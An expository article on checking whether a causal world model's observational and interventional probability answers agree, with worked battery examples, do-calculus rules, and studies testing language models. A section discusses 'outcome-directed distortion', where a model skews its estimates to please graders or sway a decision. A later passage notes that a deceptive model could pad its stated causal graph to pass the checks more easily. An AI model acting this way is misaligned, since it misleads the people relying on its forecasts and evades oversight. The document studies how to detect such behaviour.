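# Observational and interventional consistency checks for causal world models

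## Observing, intervening and what a learned causal model claims

A causal model is a mathematical description of how some variables affect others. Scientists have long written such models by hand, and machine learning now produces them too. A causal world model is a learned causal model of the environment in which a system predicts or acts. Unlike an ordinary predictor, it can be used to answer two kinds of question: how likely an outcome is if someone observes a certain fact, and how likely it is if someone makes that fact true. The two answers often differ. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person who sees the lights on in a house infers that someone is home, but a person who has just switched them on does not.

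A causal world model's observational and interventional answers can differ and still constrain each other. Once we fix which variables affect which, equations connect the two kinds of answer. If a model's answers violate those equations, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the true answers are. Consistency checks rely on these equations.

### Probabilities, arrows and equations

An observational answer is a conditional probability, written P(y | x). It equals P(x and y) divided by P(x), which is the share of cases with x that also have y. This formula does not represent causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* repeats an old example in which falling air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and then brings a storm. P(storm | low mercury) is high, but removing mercury from the tube would not cause a storm.

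A causal graph shows which variables affect which, information that the formula leaves out. It is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from variable A to variable B means that A directly affects B. "Directly" is relative to the variables in the diagram, since a finer diagram might put another variable in between. The barometer's graph has one arrow from pressure to mercury, another from pressure to storm, and none between mercury and storm. Pressure is a confounder here, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect.

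The graph shows only which variables affect which. To get numbers, one writes a structural equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) does this for a gas grill:

- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on the grill

If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, then the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. The model becomes probabilistic when some of the causes are background factors that it does not explain, and the modeller puts a probability distribution over them.

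*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines an intervention, written do(x), as a change to the model's equations. The operator replaces the equation that normally determines X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in this altered model. On the graph, the intervention cuts the arrows into X and sets X to x, but keeps the arrows out of X.

Suppose a cook who knows the grill's equations *sees* a low flame. She can infer that the knob is at low. If she instead *makes* the flame low, by pouring on kerosene and lighting it with a match, the meat still comes out rare, but she can no longer infer the knob's setting from the flame, because she has overridden the equation that connected them. A randomised controlled trial deliberately does the same thing. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, replacing the factors that normally decide it,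 such as education and health insurance.

### Five hundred batteries

The difference matters most when a real effect and a confounder are mixed together. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), an evaluation of how well language models' probability judgments fit together, includes an item about a laboratory that recorded 500 batteries. Technicians chose slow or fast charging for each battery, but not at random, and the outcome is whether the battery kept more than 80% of its capacity after 500 cycles. The batteries came from an older and a newer production line, and the model is told to assume that the line is the only factor that affected both the charging choice and the outcome.

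| Production line | Charging | Kept | Lost | Share that kept capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Slow | 22 | 86 | 0.204 |
| Older | Fast | 20 | 93 | 0.177 |
| Newer | Slow | 182 | 51 | 0.781 |
| Newer | Fast | 31 | 15 | 0.674 |

Pooling the rows gives the observational answers. Of the 341 slow-charged batteries, 204 kept their capacity, so P(kept | slow) is 0.598. Of the 159 fast-charged batteries, 51 kept theirs, so P(kept | fast) is 0.321. Slow charging looks better by 0.277.

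But the technicians slow-charged 84% of the newer batteries and only 49% of the older ones, so newer batteries make up 68% of the slow-charged group and only 29% of the fast-charged group. Newer batteries last far longer regardless of how they are charged, so much of the apparent effect of charging is due to the production line.

To find P(kept | do(slow)), cut the arrow from production line to charging and set charging to slow for every battery. The mix of lines is now that of the whole population, 221 older batteries and 279 newer ones, or 0.442 and 0.558. The arrows into capacity are still in place, so the shares in the table carry over:

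P(kept | do(slow)) = 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526

P(kept | do(fast)) = 0.442 × 0.177 + 0.558 × 0.674 = 0.454

The observational figure for slow charging has the same form, with different weights: 0.317 × 0.204 + 0.683 × 0.781 = 0.598. The weights differ because observing that a battery was charged slowly is evidence that it came from the newer line, while imposing slow charging is not. With the weights for imposed charging, the benefit of slow charging shrinks from 0.277 to 0.072, so about three quarters of the apparent advantage was not caused by slow charging.

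A correlation can disappear entirely under intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman whose occasional potassium deficiency makes her both eat bananas and get migraines. Her probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she has eaten a banana and 0.12 given that she has not. If she intervenes by making herself eat a banana or go without one, the probability is 0.26 either way.

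These results depend on the graph being correct. If the technicians had also favoured batteries from a cooler storeroom, and coolness helps batteries last, then 0.526 would be wrong and nothing in the table would reveal it. The answer would also change if the two groups, with the same counts, were low and high cell temperature during charging instead of production lines, and there were no confounders. Charging speed would then affect the outcome partly through temperature, so no correction would be needed and P(kept | do(slow)) would be 0.598. Both cases illustrate a general theorem that, without causal assumptions, even perfect observational knowledge does not determine what interventions would do. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) takes this theorem as its starting point.

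### Asking a learned model both ways

Anyone can read the equations of a hand-written model and delete one. A learned model seldom allows this, so we usually have to query it and examine its outputs, and it then matters a good deal which question the outputs answer.

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, complain that people use "world model" for next-observation predictors, simulators and the implicit knowledge in a large generative model, although only some of these specify causal mechanisms. Their running example is a robot that pushes coloured blocks around a table. Its model might learn the probability of the next state given the present state and an action. Kori and Russo point out that this probability is interventional only under certain conditions, chiefly that the actions in the training data were random or that no unmeasured factor influenced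 both the action and the result. Otherwise it is "only a predictive conditional", even though it includes an action. Suppose a human operator produced the training data and pushed the red block only when the table felt dry, which the camera could not detect. Much as with the slow-charged batteries, an unmeasured factor would have influenced both the action and the result, and the model would learn that pushes go well.

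A language model has no separate input for do(x), so the questioner has to put the intervention into words. Potash asks the model to suppose that a battery picked at random from all 500 gets the slow protocol, regardless of which line it came from. The observational question would be about a battery picked from those that did get slow charging. This difference in wording determines whether the correct answer is 0.526 or 0.598, though the seven language models that Potash tested in 2026 very rarely answered one question as if it were the other.

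The same model can also supply the inputs to the calculation. The questioner asks it for the probability that a battery comes from each line, and for the probability that a slow-charged battery from each line keeps its capacity, using separate conversations so that no answer can influence another. The answers to these observational questions, combined with the graph, imply a value for P(kept | do(slow)), which should agree with the model's direct answer to the interventional question. Potash calls the gap between the two values the residual and measures it in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. A model that got every input for the battery item right but answered 0.598 when asked directly for P(kept | do(slow)) would have a residual of about 0.29.

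This check doesn't require the table. Suppose a model estimates that half the batteries in a different factory, whose records no one has seen, come from the newer line, and that a slow-charged battery has a 0.3 chance of lasting if it comes from the older line and 0.7 if it comes from the newer one. If production line is the only confounder there, these numbers imply that a battery's chance of lasting under do(slow) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. If the model gives 0.6 instead, at least one of its numbers must be wrong, and we can tell without testing any batteries. Such checks are therefore attractive for questions about the future or untried policies, where someone has to rely on the answer before the truth is available.

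### Coherence and accuracy

Plečko and colleagues tested language models for accuracy, meaning how well their answers match the world, rather than coherence, meaning how well the answers agree with each other. They asked questions such as whether a person of a given age has ever used marijuana, and compared the spread of answers with real figures from ten large datasets on the US population, covering matters such as health, income and drug use. The models of late 2025 did poorly. The researchers argue that such models' interventional answers are therefore also suspect, because a causal calculation that starts from the wrong observational probabilities isn't guaranteed to be right. They seem right that there is no guarantee, but a model might still get the size of an effect roughly right, even if its answers about the population are inaccurate, because it learned the result of a randomised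 trial from its training text.

The consistency of those models' answers is separate from their accuracy. A model that answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly coherent on the battery item (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5) but useless. Passing a consistency check is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, whereas failing one proves there is an error, given the graph. Potash quantifies this with the residual, which can never exceed the sum of the errors in the direct and implied answers. The residual is therefore a lower bound on their combined error, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong.

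Consistency checks of this sort do not require a causal model. *Do System One Decisions Add Up? (2026)* applies one to systems that sort texts into a hierarchy of mutually exclusive labels, where estimates for the parts should combine into the estimate for the whole. It also relates the disagreements to the systems' accuracy and calibration. Answers that fail this check are probabilistically incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could give them. The battery item instead tests for causal incoherence, where no single causal model with the stated graph could give both the observational and interventional answers.

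### Outcome-directed distortion

Most wrong answers are simply mistakes. The worry that gives these checks their interest in AI safety is about a different kind of wrong answer, one that a model gives because of what the answer will bring about. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish honestly predicting the consequences of actions from making predictions "in order to influence outcomes". An honest predictor in their sense can be badly mistaken, for want of data or computing power or because it began from a poor prior. What it may not do is let the value of an answer's downstream effects play any part in the answer. (Their own proposal, the Scientist AI design, tries to secure this through the way it trains its central component.)

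Outcome-directed distortion is a departure from a model's best estimate that occurs because the altered answer makes some outcome more likely. It does not require a conscious plan. If training rewarded a model for pleasing its graders, and the model now shifts its estimates towards what the listener hopes to hear, that is outcome-directed distortion, and the outcome is approval.

The "because" matters most, since a model can be wrong for other reasons. Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to adopt slow charging, and a model gives 0.598 for P(kept | do(slow)) when the correct value is 0.526. The model may never have learned that there were two production lines, in which case 0.598 is its best estimate and it has not departed from it. This ignorance can be coherent, since such a model might also give 0.598 for each line separately, with a residual of zero. Or the model may have learned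 about batteries from the brochures of a company that sells slow chargers, which is bias in the data. This is harder to recognise from outside because the error consistently favours an outcome that somebody wants, but the bias is already in the best estimate and would stay the same if the answer had no bearing on anyone's decision. Random error changes with the wording of the question and is as often too low as too high, so averaging the answers across wordings removes most of it.

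A distorted model, by contrast, has 0.526 as its best estimate but gives 0.598 because the higher figure makes the laboratory likelier to choose slow charging. If a lower figure made that choice likelier instead, the model's answer should move the other way. The phrase "best estimate" is problematic because it assumes that a trained network holds an estimate separate from the answers it gives. Bengio and colleagues concede that the problem of finding out what a model internally believes is not fully solved, even for their own design.

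If the distorted model's other answers are unchanged, its residual on the battery item is 0.29. A model that treated "charged slowly by order" as "found to have been charged slowly" by mistake would have the same residual, and a distorted model could reduce its residual to zero by also raising its estimate for the newer line. It is therefore unclear how much a residual reveals about motive. We need to find out which equations the checks require under each graph, and what can still be tested when people disagree about the graph or do not know it. We also need to find out whether checks that mix observational and interventional answers expose outcome-directed distortion any better than checks of the ordinary probability laws, which are simpler and need no graph.

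## The equations that link observational and interventional answers

The battery calculation worked because imposing a charging protocol changed one term and left the others unchanged. Intervening on a variable in any causal graph without cycles likewise changes only that variable's term, and every equation used in these consistency checks follows from this property.

### Deleting a factor

If a graph includes every relevant variable, the joint probability of all of them splits into one factor per variable. Each factor is the probability of that variable given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. For the batteries:

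P(line, charging, kept) = P(line) × P(charging | line) × P(kept | charging, line)

The middle factor describes how the technicians chose. An order to charge every battery slowly overrides their choice, so we delete that factor and set charging to slow in the others:

P(line, kept | do(slow)) = P(line) × P(kept | slow, line)

This is the truncated factorization. In general, it gives the distribution under do(x) by multiplying the factors of all variables except X, with X set to x wherever it appears as a parent. Summing over the two production lines here gives the 0.526 found earlier. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (Freni, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) also lists two older names for the truncated factorization, the g-formula and the manipulated density.

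The product includes factors even for variables that nobody measured. If the laboratory had not recorded the production line, it could not compute either of the remaining factors. It would then have to look for an equal expression that uses only recorded variables. That requires a way to read from the graph which variables are informative about which others.

### d-separation

A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Whether one end of a path is evidence about the other depends on what else we know and on how the arrows meet at the variables in between.

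In the graph mercury ← pressure → storm, low mercury is evidence of a storm. But a forecaster who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more from the barometer, because knowing the middle variable blocks the path. The same is true of a chain, such as gas level → flame → meat on the grill from the earlier example.

A collider, a variable where two arrows meet head to head, works the other way round. The path through it is blocked until we learn its value or the value of something further down that depends on it. In gas level → flame ← igniter, the gas level is no evidence about whether anyone pressed the igniter. But a cook who pressed it and sees no flame can infer that the gas is off. Finding the meat raw would be nearly as good evidence, because whether the meat cooks depends on the flame.

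A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. S d-separates A from B if it blocks every path between them. In that case, A and B are independent given S in every distribution that factorizes according to the graph, which means that P(a | b, s) = P(a | s). A graph therefore implies equalities among purely observational answers. In the barometer graph, for example, a model's probability of a storm given the pressure must not change when we also condition on the mercury level.

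### Three rules and three pairs of questions

The do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in 1995, extends this to probabilities that contain an intervention. Each of its three rules equates two probabilities when a d-separation holds in a copy of the graph with certain arrows deleted. *Introduction to Judea Pearl's Do-Calculus* (2013) proves the rules by applying d-separation to those altered graphs. Below, X, Y, Z and W are disjoint sets of variables, and X and W may be empty.

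Under **Rule 1**, we can add or drop the observation z if X and W d-separate Y from Z once we delete the arrows into X. In that case, P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w).

Suppose that the shift on duty influenced only which protocol the technicians chose. A model must then give the same probability that a battery keeps its capacity if someone orders slow charging for it, whether or not the query adds that the battery arrived on the night shift. The order removes the arrows into charging, which leaves the shift connected to nothing. The two probabilities can differ for batteries that the technicians *chose* to charge slowly, because charging is a collider between shift and production line, so among those batteries the shift is evidence about the line.

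**Rule 2** lets us exchange an intervention on Z for an observation of Z: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z once we delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.

We can ask about a battery from the newer production line that is charged slowly by order, or about one that the technicians chose to charge slowly. Both answers should be 0.781. Deleting the arrow out of charging leaves only the path through the production line, and both questions state the line, which blocks that path. If neither question states the line, the condition fails and the answers can differ. In this case they are 0.526 and 0.598.

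**Rule 3: adding or dropping an intervention.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z once we delete the arrows into X and the arrows into every member of Z that is not an ancestor of a member of W. (We look for these ancestors after deleting the arrows into X.)

A causal world model must give the same chance of a storm today whether or not someone drains the mercury from the barometer, because the barometer does not affect the weather.

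The clause about ancestors prevents a mistake. Suppose an assistant copies the mercury level into a logbook, and both questions now include the fact that today's entry is low. With no intervention, the entry is evidence of low pressure and so of a storm, but if someone has drained the tube, it is evidence of neither. The two answers should therefore differ. Rule 3 does not equate them, because mercury is an ancestor of the entry, so the arrow from pressure to mercury stays in the graph and the path from mercury to storm stays open.

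### The back-door formula and the residual

Most checks that people run combine several applications of these rules in an adjustment formula, an equation that computes an interventional probability from observational ones. The back-door formula is the commonest:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | x, z)

The adjustment formula holds if Z satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y. Z must contain no descendant of X, and it must block every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. If X and Y are sets of variables, Z must block such paths for every pair of a cause in X and an outcome in Y, as *Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making* (2026) explains.

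By the law of total probability, P(y | do(x)) is the sum over z of P(z | do(x)) P(y | do(x), z). Rule 3 turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z), since nothing in Z is downstream of X, and Rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z), since Z blocks the back-door paths. When a model fails the check, we can also check its intermediate probabilities to find the step that went wrong. For example, an order to charge every battery slowly cannot change where a battery came from, so the share from the newer line should still be 0.558. If the model gives 0.683, it has treated the order as evidence about the line.

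The residual measures the size of the failure. As a formula, it is

residual = logit(direct answer) − logit(implied answer), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A positive residual means the direct answer is the higher of the two. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Because the logit is infinite at 0 and 1, Potash first raises any probability below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowers any above 0.99 to 0.99. For a confounder with K states, his procedure takes 1 + 2K separate conversations: one for the direct answer, K for the weights P(z) and K for the conditional probabilities. The last weight could be found by subtraction, but asking for all K shows whether they add up to 1, which is a check on ordinary probability, not causation.

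The formula assumes that every combination of x and z can occur. Chen (2026), in *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus*, constructs a case where the back-door criterion holds but the formula can give the wrong answer. The confounder z is a random number with mean zero, the treatment x always equals z, and the outcome is x + z plus noise. Because x and z are always equal in the data, x + z and 2x both fit the average outcome perfectly. Under an intervention that sets x, the true average outcome is x. Adjusting with x + z gives this answer, but adjusting with 2x gives 2x.

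A laboratory that slow-charged every newer battery and fast-charged every older one would have the same problem. Its observational probabilities would not constrain how well a slow-charged older battery would perform, so a residual that depends on that performance would not reveal a contradiction.

### When nobody recorded the confounder

Suppose a second laboratory did not record production lines, but did record whether each cell stayed cool while charging. The back-door formula is now useless, because the variable it needs is missing. The front-door formula can take its place if we are willing to assume three things about the recorded variable M (here, cell temperature):

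- M lies on every directed path from X to Y, so that charging speed affects capacity only through temperature
- no open back-door path runs from X to M, so that nothing else influences both charging speed and temperature
- X blocks every back-door path from M to Y

The formula is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

where x′ runs over all values of X, whichever one we impose. Say the technicians slow-charged half of the batteries. Of the slow-charged cells 80% stayed cool, and of the fast-charged ones 20%. The shares that kept their capacity are:

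| Cell temperature | Slow-charged | Fast-charged | Average, weighting each protocol by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed cool | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ran hot | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

At the same temperature, slow-charged batteries do better by 0.2. By assumption charging has no effect except through temperature, so this gap must come from the missing confounder: the technicians gave slow charging to better batteries. Averaging across each row removes it, which leaves 0.6 and 0.3 as the chances of lasting if someone *keeps* the cell cool or lets it run hot. Slow charging keeps 80% of cells cool, so

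P(kept | do(slow)) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

whereas the observational answer uses the slow-charged column:

P(kept | slow) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

A model that answers 0.64 to both questions has a residual of 0.575 − 0.160, or about 0.42. For fast charging, the observational answer is 0.26 and the interventional answer is 0.36, so a model that makes the same mistake has a residual of about −0.47. Together, the two mistakes make slow charging look 38 points better than fast charging, when the real difference is 18 points.

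Freni and colleagues derive the front-door formula in seven steps. Two of them only apply the law of total probability. The other five each use a rule of the do-calculus, so each amounts to a pair of questions with the same answer:

| Ask for the chance that... | Then for the chance that... | Rule | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cell stays cool if someone orders slow charging | a cell stays cool if the technicians chose slow charging | 2 | 0.8 |
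| a battery lasts if someone orders slow charging and the cell happens to stay cool | a battery lasts if someone orders slow charging and also keeps the cell cool | 2 | 0.6 |
| a battery lasts if someone orders slow charging and keeps the cell cool | a battery lasts if someone keeps the cell cool | 3 | 0.6 |
| the technicians chose slow charging, if someone keeps the cell cool | the technicians chose slow charging | 3 | 0.5 |
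| a battery lasts if the technicians chose slow charging and someone keeps the cell cool | a battery lasts if the technicians chose slow charging and the cell happened to stay cool | 2 | 0.7 |

The second row is probably the easiest to get wrong, because its two cases differ by only a few words. A slow-charged battery that stayed cool has a 0.7 chance of lasting if the technicians picked the protocol and a 0.6 chance if someone imposed it.

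### When the observational answers settle the matter

An interventional probability is identifiable if the graph and the observational probabilities fix it uniquely. Pearl puts this in terms of pairs of models: if two models both satisfy the assumptions in the graph and agree on every observational probability, they must also agree on the interventional one. Identifiability is what gives the residual a meaning, since the formula has to produce *the* implied answer and not one of several that the graph would allow. The second laboratory's P(kept | do(slow)) is identifiable only because it recorded temperatures. (Some constraints survive without identifiability, but they are looser.)

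To show that a probability is identifiable, one applies the three rules until no do( ) remains. Pearl conjectured that these rules suffice, meaning that if no sequence of steps removes the do( ), the observational probabilities do not determine the answer. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) gives one of two proofs of this, both dating from 2006. Failing to find a sequence by hand does not prove that there is none, but some algorithms always halt, either with a formula or with a report that no formula exists. For any agreed graph, one can therefore find out in advance whether this kind of check is available.

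That result assumes that we start from the joint distribution of all the recorded variables. People who question a language model rarely have this, because the joint distribution of ten yes/no variables has 1,023 free numbers and a questioner will ask for perhaps a dozen. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) covers the wider problem, where we have only an arbitrary collection of smaller distributions. It gives the first formal definition of completeness, confirms that the classical completeness results hold under that definition, and presents a counterexample to completeness for the wider problem.

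The graph has four recorded variables, X, W, Z and T, and one hidden variable. We know how X varies with Z, how X varies with T, and how Z varies with W, and we want to know how W varies with T. Any two models with this graph that agree on the three known pairs must agree on the fourth. Yet no sequence of do-calculus and ordinary probability steps expresses the fourth distribution in terms of the other three. Kivva and colleagues compare this to polynomials of degree five, which have roots even though no general formula in radicals gives them.

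Their strict definition of a derivation requires each step to rewrite a term already in the expression, without introducing a new quantity. The answer might be derivable under a looser definition. Still, anyone who compiles a list of consistency checks by applying the rules to a handful of a model's answers should expect to miss some valid checks.

### Two adjustment sets for one effect

Often a graph allows several valid adjustments for the same effect, and they must all give the same number. Suppose that batteries from the newer line last longer only because the line makes thinner electrodes. The back-door path is now charging ← line → thickness → capacity, and we can block it by adjusting for the line, for the thickness, or for both. So a model's answers should satisfy

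Σ_line P(line) P(kept | slow, line) = Σ_thickness P(thickness) P(kept | slow, thickness)

Neither side of the equation contains an intervention, so the check needs only the graph and observational questions. It tests whether the model's observational answers satisfy the independences that the graph implies. A model could pass it and still answer the interventional question badly.

Comparing two implied values is more informative alongside a direct answer, because it can help locate an error that a single residual only detects. Suppose a model's answers imply 0.53 by way of the line and 0.52 by way of the thickness, but its direct answer is 0.60, giving residuals of 0.29 and 0.33. The two implied values share no inputs, so the direct answer is more likely to be wrong, though similar errors may have affected both implied values.

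Su and Henckel (2022), in *A Robustness Test for Estimating Total Effects with Covariate Adjustment*, take the data as given and use the same equality to test the graph, whereas a consistency check takes the graph as given and tests the model. They work with linear equations, where the effect of X on Y is a single number, and use an exact condition for valid adjustment that is slightly more permissive than the back-door criterion. The adjustment set must block every non-causal path between X and Y. It must also leave out X, the variables on the causal paths from X to Y and everything downstream of those variables, but it may include other descendants of X.

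Su and Henckel's worked example shows that estimates can agree and still be wrong. The true effect is 1, but three adjustment sets that are valid under a mistaken graph all give 1.25. A fourth set, with seven variables, gives 1, and the disagreement exposes the mistake. Under another mistaken graph, every valid set gives 1.5, so no choice of sets would reveal the problem. Su and Henckel recommend choosing sets that together cover as many of the permitted variables as possible, have few variables in common, and include some small sets.

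That advice is for testing, and a larger adjustment set may be better for getting the effect right when the graph is in doubt. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) examines a small graph with the same three options as the batteries (adjusting for either variable or both) and considers which adjustments remain valid if the graph omits some arrows or hidden confounders. Adjusting for both variables remains valid whenever adjusting for either one alone does. This doesn't hold for every graph, because an extra variable can be a collider, and adjusting for it can open a path that was closed.

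### Checking the formula itself

All of these checks require a correct formula for the graph. If the formula is wrong, even a perfectly coherent model will show a residual because of the questioner's error. Freni and colleagues call deciding whether a given formula is correct *verification*, and show that the existing algorithms do not solve this problem.

Those algorithms return one correct formula, but they don't determine whether another proposed formula is also correct. Freni and colleagues illustrate this with two graphs in which X affects Y through M. In one graph, C is a common cause of X and Y, and the standard algorithm returns the back-door formula with C. In the other, C is a common effect of X and Y, and the algorithm returns P(y | x). Each of these formulas is incorrect for the other graph. The front-door formula with M is correct for both graphs, but the algorithm doesn't return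 it for either.

Adjusting for C can give even the wrong sign for the average of Y. In their numerical version of the common-effect graph, the average under do(x = 1) is 1, but adjusting for C gives −1/3.

An alternative is to search for a derivation from P(y | do(x)) to the proposed formula. A systematic search will eventually find a derivation if one exists, but it may never stop if none does, because one can always lengthen a derivation by multiplying by a term that equals 1 and then removing it. Freni and colleagues suspect that no procedure could settle every case, but they do not prove it.

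So they try to refute the formula instead. Their program assigns random linear equations with Gaussian noise to the graph, computes the true effect of the intervention, and compares it with the formula's output. One disagreement is enough to reject the formula. A wrong formula can agree by luck, for instance if a coefficient is drawn as exactly zero, but they prove that this has probability zero, so with exact arithmetic one random draw would be enough. They use the method to find every set of variables for which the front-door formula works in a given graph, including some that the usual front-door criterion rejects. For one example, they also prove that the formula holds whatever form the equations take.

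A formula that passes is correct for linear Gaussian models but may be wrong for all others, and the questions people ask language models mostly involve yes/no variables. A questioner could adapt the test by filling the graph with random probability tables, which takes little compute for graphs as small as these.

### Checking formulas that language models write

*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies derivation search to the output of language models. On benchmarks that require a causal expression, graders usually compare the model's answer with a reference symbol by symbol, so they mark an answer wrong if it is written differently, even when it equals the reference under the graph. The paper's program, DoVerifier, starts from one of the two expressions and applies the rules of do-calculus and probability,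 trying the shortest derivations first, until it reaches the other expression or a limit on the number of steps.

He and colleagues first built more than 10,000 pairs of equivalent expressions by applying one to four rules at random, on graphs of up to ten variables, and DoVerifier recognised every pair as equivalent. This confirms that the program can retrace its own rules, as expected. The more interesting test used CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions with known graphs. Four open models of seven or eight billion parameters wrote an expression and a graph for each question, and the researchers scored the answers in three ways. In a further run, a program checked each expression for faults using only the graph the model had written, and the model could try once more after receiving feedback on them.

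| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier | DoVerifier, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

For Mistral 7B, more than a third of all answers were correct but did not match the reference. The GPT-4o column shows the risk of using a language model to judge answers. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although 88% matched the reference exactly, so it wrongly rejected at least 22% of all the Llama answers.

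The gains from feedback are harder to interpret. He and colleagues concede that some of the improvement may come from asking the models again, and they did not run the comparison that would separate this effect from that of the feedback. The models they tested are also small and old, and some newer models score close to the maximum on CLadder.

If DoVerifier finds a derivation, the two expressions are equal under the graph, but if it finds none within its limit (20 steps on CLadder), the answer may be wrong or the derivation may just be longer. He and colleagues tend to read a failed search as a causal error. That is probably right most of the time on graphs with a few variables, but given what Freni and colleagues found about such searches, a failed search does not prove that the answer is wrong.

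DoVerifier is also narrow in scope. He and colleagues define it for single probabilities such as P(y | do(x), z), which excludes sums of products like the back-door and front-door formulas. It also checks only the expression a model writes, not the numbers the model gives. For example, a model could correctly replace P(kept | do(slow), newer line) with P(kept | slow, newer line) under Rule 2, but give 0.7 for one and 0.8 for the other when asked in separate conversations. DoVerifier would accept the replacement, and finding the inconsistency would require comparing the two numbers.

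## What can be tested without an agreed causal graph

Every check described so far starts from a causal graph. Potash could specify which graph to assume because the battery items are exercises. For most questions that matter, people disagree about the graph's arrows even when they agree on all the numbers, so a tester has to decide whose graph to use.

### The tester's graph, the model's, or none

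If the tester draws the graph, a failed check shows that the model's answers don't fit the tester's assumptions, which may be wrong. Suppose a model answers 0.48 for P(kept | do(slow)) based on the assumption that the technicians also favoured batteries from a cool storeroom. A tester who thinks that production line is the only confounder will record a residual of about −0.18, but this reflects different assumptions about the storeroom, not a contradiction in the model's answers. A failed check can be explained this way only when the question leaves the graph open, which Potash's items do not.

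The tester could instead ask the model to list the variables and arrows, and then build the checks from its reply. A failure then means that the model's numbers conflict with its stated assumptions, though the numbers could still be fine if the model described its assumptions badly. A bigger problem is that the model's reply determines how hard the test is. Each extra arrow or hidden confounder tends to remove an equation that the model's answers would have to satisfy, so a deceptive model could add them to make the test easier to pass.

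A check that uses no graph avoids both problems. If a model fails such a check, no causal model without cycles, whatever its arrows and hidden variables, could have produced the model's answers. But many wrong models pass these checks.

### A limit that holds under every graph

Go back to the 500 batteries and forget the production lines. The technicians slow-charged 341 batteries, of which 204 kept their capacity and 137 did not. If someone had ordered slow charging for all 500, nothing would have changed for those 341. The only unknown is how the other 159 would have done. Perhaps none of them would have lasted, or perhaps all of them would, so P(kept | do(slow)) must lie between 204/500 and 363/500. In general,

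P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ 1 − P(x, not y)

The left half is the simplest case of a set of inequalities that Tian, Kang and Pearl (2006), in *A Characterization of Interventional Distributions in Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, prove for every acyclic graph with any number of hidden variables. To see why it holds, let u stand for all the hidden background factors and suppose that Y does not affect X. Then

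P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(u) P(y | x, u)

P(x, y) = Σ_u P(u) P(x | u) P(y | x, u)

The second sum has the extra factor P(x | u), which is at most 1, so the second sum is at most the first. (If Y does affect X, then setting X to x doesn't change Y, so P(y | do(x)) equals P(y), which is at least P(x, y).) Applying the same inequality to "not y" gives the right half.

| Protocol imposed | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Width | Answer if line is the only confounder |
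|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.408 | 0.726 | 0.318 | 0.526 |
| Fast | 0.102 | 0.784 | 0.682 | 0.454 |

The width of the interval, its upper limit minus its lower limit, is 1 − P(x, not y) − P(x, y), which equals 1 − P(x). This is the probability that x does not occur without intervention. For slow charging, the width is 0.318, the share of batteries that the technicians fast-charged.

This limits consistency checks for untried policies, where they looked most useful. If a model gives a 2% chance that a government will adopt some tax, its forecast probability of an outcome under an imposed tax can fall anywhere in an interval 0.98 wide and still pass. The check is strict only for actions that someone was very likely to take anyway.

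The check also can't catch the most obvious causal mistake, which is to give P(y | x) as the answer for P(y | do(x)). P(y | x) always lies inside the interval, because P(x, y) equals P(x) × P(y | x) and so can't exceed P(y | x), and the same goes for "not y". A model that answers 0.598 whether the technicians chose slow charging or someone imposed it will therefore pass. Two of the models that Potash tested ignored the confounder in this way on an item with 300 batteries, once for slow charging and once for fast, and the check would have passed both answers.

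We also can't tell from the limits which protocol is better. On the battery counts, the benefit of slow over fast charging could be anything from 0.408 − 0.784 = −0.376 to 0.726 − 0.102 = 0.624. With two options, this range always has a width of 1 and includes zero.

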